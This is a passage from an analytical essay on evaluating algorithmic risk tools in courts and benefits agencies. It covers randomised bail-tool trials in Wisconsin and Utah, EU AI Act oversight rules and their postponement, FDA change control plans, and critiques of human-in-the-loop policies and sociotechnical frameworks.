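The first results covered 1,891 defendants. Judges released 705 defendants without cash bail in each group, so the tool seemed to have almost no effect. But in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compared the judges' decisions with the tool's recommendations, including those the judges had not seen. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

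| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail, all cases | 25% | 26% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended release without it | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |

The tool made judges more lenient towards some defendants and harsher towards others, and the two changes cancelled out in the total. The last row also shows why an agency needs a comparison group. Judges agreed with 70% of the recommendations without seeing them, so the tool probably did not cause most of their agreement when they did see them.

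Whether the decisions improved is harder to establish because of selective labels. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that randomisation solves part of this problem. Suppose 1,000 defendants go into each group, with these invented results:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail, no new arrest | 600 | 620 |
| Released without bail, new arrest | 150 | 140 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 240 |

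An unknown number *N* of the 1,000 people in each group would stay out of trouble if released without bail. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, *N* should be about the same in both. The number of people who received bail unnecessarily is *N* − 600 without the score and *N* − 620 with it, so the score prevented 20 unnecessary bail decisions. It also prevented 10 releases that led to a new arrest, which makes 30 fewer mistakes in total. The researchers can calculate this difference even though they cannot know how many mistakes either group contains.

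In the real data, the score did not significantly change the rate of mistakes. The researchers also estimated a range for how the tool would have done alone, and found it would have required bail unnecessarily more often than judges did. The same was true of Llama 3, an older language model, when it decided from the same information. Whether judges or the tool alone are better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. When the concern was missed court dates, judges were clearly preferable if an unnecessary bail decision was at least 1.63 times as bad as a mistaken release. When the concern was violent crime, they were clearly preferable if it was at least 0.35 times as bad.

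### Why better predictions might not have helped

The full trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with two years of follow-up. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the final report, confirms that the tool modestly shifted decisions towards its recommendations. For example, among defendants with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% avoided cash bail when the tool was available, compared with 58% when it was not. But the tool had no detectable effect on accusations of new crime (28% of defendants in the group with the tool and 27% in the other group), missed court dates, days in jail or the measures of racial fairness.

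Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The tool may have predicted poorly in Dane County, where defendants with high risk scores for missing court did so only slightly more often than those with low scores. Bail may also have had little effect. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would behave better because of the bail decision. If that is right, even a perfect tool could have prevented at most five incidents per 100 defendants. Testing the tool's accuracy would not have revealed this limit, because it depends on how much bail decisions change defendants' behavior.

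In this design, the same judges decided cases with and without the score. If a judge learned from the printouts which facts raised a score, and then focused more on those facts in every case, the comparison would miss that effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that no such spillover occurred, and used only each person's first arrest to make this more plausible. To measure how a model changes a whole workplace, an agency would have to assign entire courts or offices at random, and it would need many of them.

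*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) addresses a limitation of risk scores, which predict only what will happen without intervention. Suppose two defendants each have a 60% risk of a new arrest if released without bail. Bail would lower the risk to 10% for one and leave it at 60% for the other. Both get the same risk score, although bail is useful only for the first. The paper proposes scores that take into account what would happen under each decision and how bad each result would be. The researchers have developed a way to evaluate decisions by this standard, but not yet a score for courts to use.

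The researchers applied it to a second trial of the same assessment, with 9,855 cases in Utah, where judges decided from paper files. In Wisconsin the tool's recommendations were harsher than the judges' decisions, but in Utah the reverse was true. Without the score, Utah judges set cash bail against a recommendation of release in 52.7% of all cases, compared with 46.1% when they saw it. Whether this was an improvement depends on how the possible harms are weighted. The more weight the researchers gave to the harm done by cash bail, the more often decisions with the score were judged better, but for many other combinations of weights the result was unclear.

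The two trials suggest that an agency cannot rely on results from another place, even for the same tool. Results also may not last. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) examines a Texas county that introduced risk assessment overnight. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but the effect disappeared within two months. An evaluation that ended after six weeks would have reported a success. Cherns's principle of incompletion, which holds that design never finishes, also applies to evaluation.

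### Rules in the European Union and the United States

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, including tools that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

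Two other articles deal with feedback loops. Article 15 covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go into use. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must address any loops that remain. The article less clearly covers a fixed model that an agency replaces every few years. Article 10 helps fill that gap because it requires developers to examine their training data for bias, especially where outputs influence future inputs. A developer who trained a new model on cases the old one had flagged would have to consider how those flags affected the labels.

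These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for benefits tools in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. By October 2026 only one of the harmonised standards was ready, and it covered developers' quality management.

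The amendments also make it easier to monitor final decisions. The original Act allowed developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this was strictly necessary to find and correct bias. A new Article 4a extends this permission to organisations that use the systems. According to the amending law, these organisations' actions can also cause bias, which is the main lesson of the Kentucky bail reform. Under strict safeguards, a benefits office could therefore check whether its reviewers clear wrong flags less often for one ethnic group. But another amendment weakens the duty to train staff. Organisations no longer have to ensure that staff know enough about AI, only to take measures that support their learning.

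The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many medical AI tools as devices. Since 2022, federal law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a *predetermined change control plan* when it applies for approval. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new application. The agency's final guidance, from December 2024, recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, set out how the manufacturer will retrain, test and release the new version, and assess the benefits and risks. The changed device must still serve its original purpose.

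This arrangement suits retraining because the manufacturer has to choose its tests before seeing the results, but its value depends on the test data. The retrained model in the earlier sepsis example underestimated the risk to untreated patients, yet it would look accurate on the hospital's recent records. A good plan would therefore require information about who received treatment and, ideally, a test of how doctors perform with the new version.

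The FDA's rules do not cover tools used in benefits decisions or courts. They also exclude some medical software that lets doctors independently review the basis for its recommendations. This exemption relies on doctors to notice bad advice, but the evidence on how well people do this is mixed.

### The limits of a human in the loop

Many policies rely on a person to catch an algorithm's mistakes. Green (2022) examined 41 of them in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and argued that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Worse, having a person involved can make a faulty tool seem acceptable and shift blame from the agency that chose it to the official who used it. Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public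 could then review and approve the plan before the agency went ahead.

Judges in Wisconsin appear to have made better decisions than the tool would have made alone, and child welfare workers in Allegheny County narrowed a racial gap in the algorithm's recommendations. The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is therefore too sweeping. Green has a stronger case in asking for evidence. Article 14 requires a system that people can oversee effectively, but it does not require an agency to run a trial showing that its own staff catch errors. An agency might give staff an override button and a training course without finding out whether the staff improve the model's decisions.

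Green's proposal has drawbacks. A small agency may not have enough cases for a convincing trial, and a strict burden of proof on new tools can keep an existing process in place even when it is no better, as in Amsterdam. A fairer rule would require similar evidence about the process the algorithm would replace.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, object that laws often require a human without saying what the person is supposed to do. People may be there to correct errors, justify decisions, treat those affected with dignity or take responsibility when something goes wrong. These roles need different working conditions. A Nevada referee who is supposed to correct legal errors in AI-drafted rulings needs time to examine the evidence independently, and ten minutes may not be enough. A referee who is supposed to ensure that claimants get a fair hearing needs good contact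 with them, which a better draft cannot provide.

Crootof and colleagues also warn that a team of people and machines can combine the weaknesses of both instead of their strengths. They want lawmakers to regulate the whole system of human and machine. This is close to the sociotechnical position, although they reach it through law and experience with railways, nuclear power and medical devices. Their approach would require somebody to say what the referee should achieve, though it would not settle how much time or authority the referee needs.

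### New sociotechnical frameworks for AI

Several researchers have tried to update sociotechnical theory for AI. In *An intelligent sociotechnical systems (iSTS) framework*, Xu and Gao (2024) argue that early researchers designed jobs around fixed technology, whereas AI can learn, behave unpredictably and do some of a collaborator's work. They extend joint optimisation beyond the workplace to four levels: individuals, organisations, the wider network of connected systems, and society.

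Xu and Gao are right that a changing model is a problem for the older theory, but the framework they propose is untested. They developed it by reviewing research, comparing AI with earlier technology and looking for gaps in existing design principles. Their case study applies the framework to current practice in human-centred AI and produces a second framework. It does not compare workplaces that followed the principles with others that did not. The extra levels also make joint optimisation harder. A benefits office can count wrongful refusals, but it is unclear how it would weigh them against effects on society as a whole, or who would have the authority to do so.

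Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, adds methods and design processes, and insists that people keep final decision-making authority. That may be a good principle on democratic or legal grounds, but it might not improve accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people who make the final decision with AI's help often do worse than the AI alone.

In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, published by the research institute Data & Society, Chen and Metcalf recommend that policymakers ask what systems surround a technology, what problem it can actually solve and what inequalities of power are involved. One of their examples is an app that American home care workers have had to use since Congress passed a law in 2016. It tracks their location and requires them to log their activities, partly to prevent fraud. Much of their work does not divide into separate tasks,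 and many workers felt burdened and watched. Chen and Metcalf suggest that lawmakers should have studied how the workers did their jobs and considered whether to use surveillance at all.

These questions are useful because they can lead an agency to conclude that it should not buy a tool, which a comparison of two models cannot do. They are less useful for choosing between reasonable designs. Two officials could ask all three about the same benefits model and reach opposite conclusions, and the brief offers no measurement to settle their disagreement. Its examples show that ignoring work practice can cause failure, but not that asking the questions in advance prevents it.

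Chen and Metcalf themselves complain that "sociotechnical" has become vague. Governments use the word without defining it, AI companies apply it to many kinds of safety work, and some engineers use it for any social problem they consider someone else's job. This vagueness makes the idea hard to turn into rules. During negotiations over the AI Act, a European Parliament committee proposed that standards should take account of "sociotechnical aspects", but the final text refers to technical standards. Chen and Metcalf's definition, which treats society and technology as one system, is clearer about what to examine than about what to expect.

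The charge of vagueness is therefore fair for much current use, but less so for the original theory. Joint optimisation implies that the best work practice can depend on the technology, and an agency could test this. In the earlier example, a new tool and a new practice each made decisions worse alone but better together. To test for such an interaction, the agency would randomly assign all four combinations of old and new tool and practice, then compare the results. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the effect of a single change takes about four times as many cases, so a trial that needed 1,900 cases to test a score would need about 7,600, which is still fewer than the Utah trial had. The harder problem is that caseworkers cannot easily switch work practices from one file to the next, so the agency would probably have to assign whole offices to each combination.
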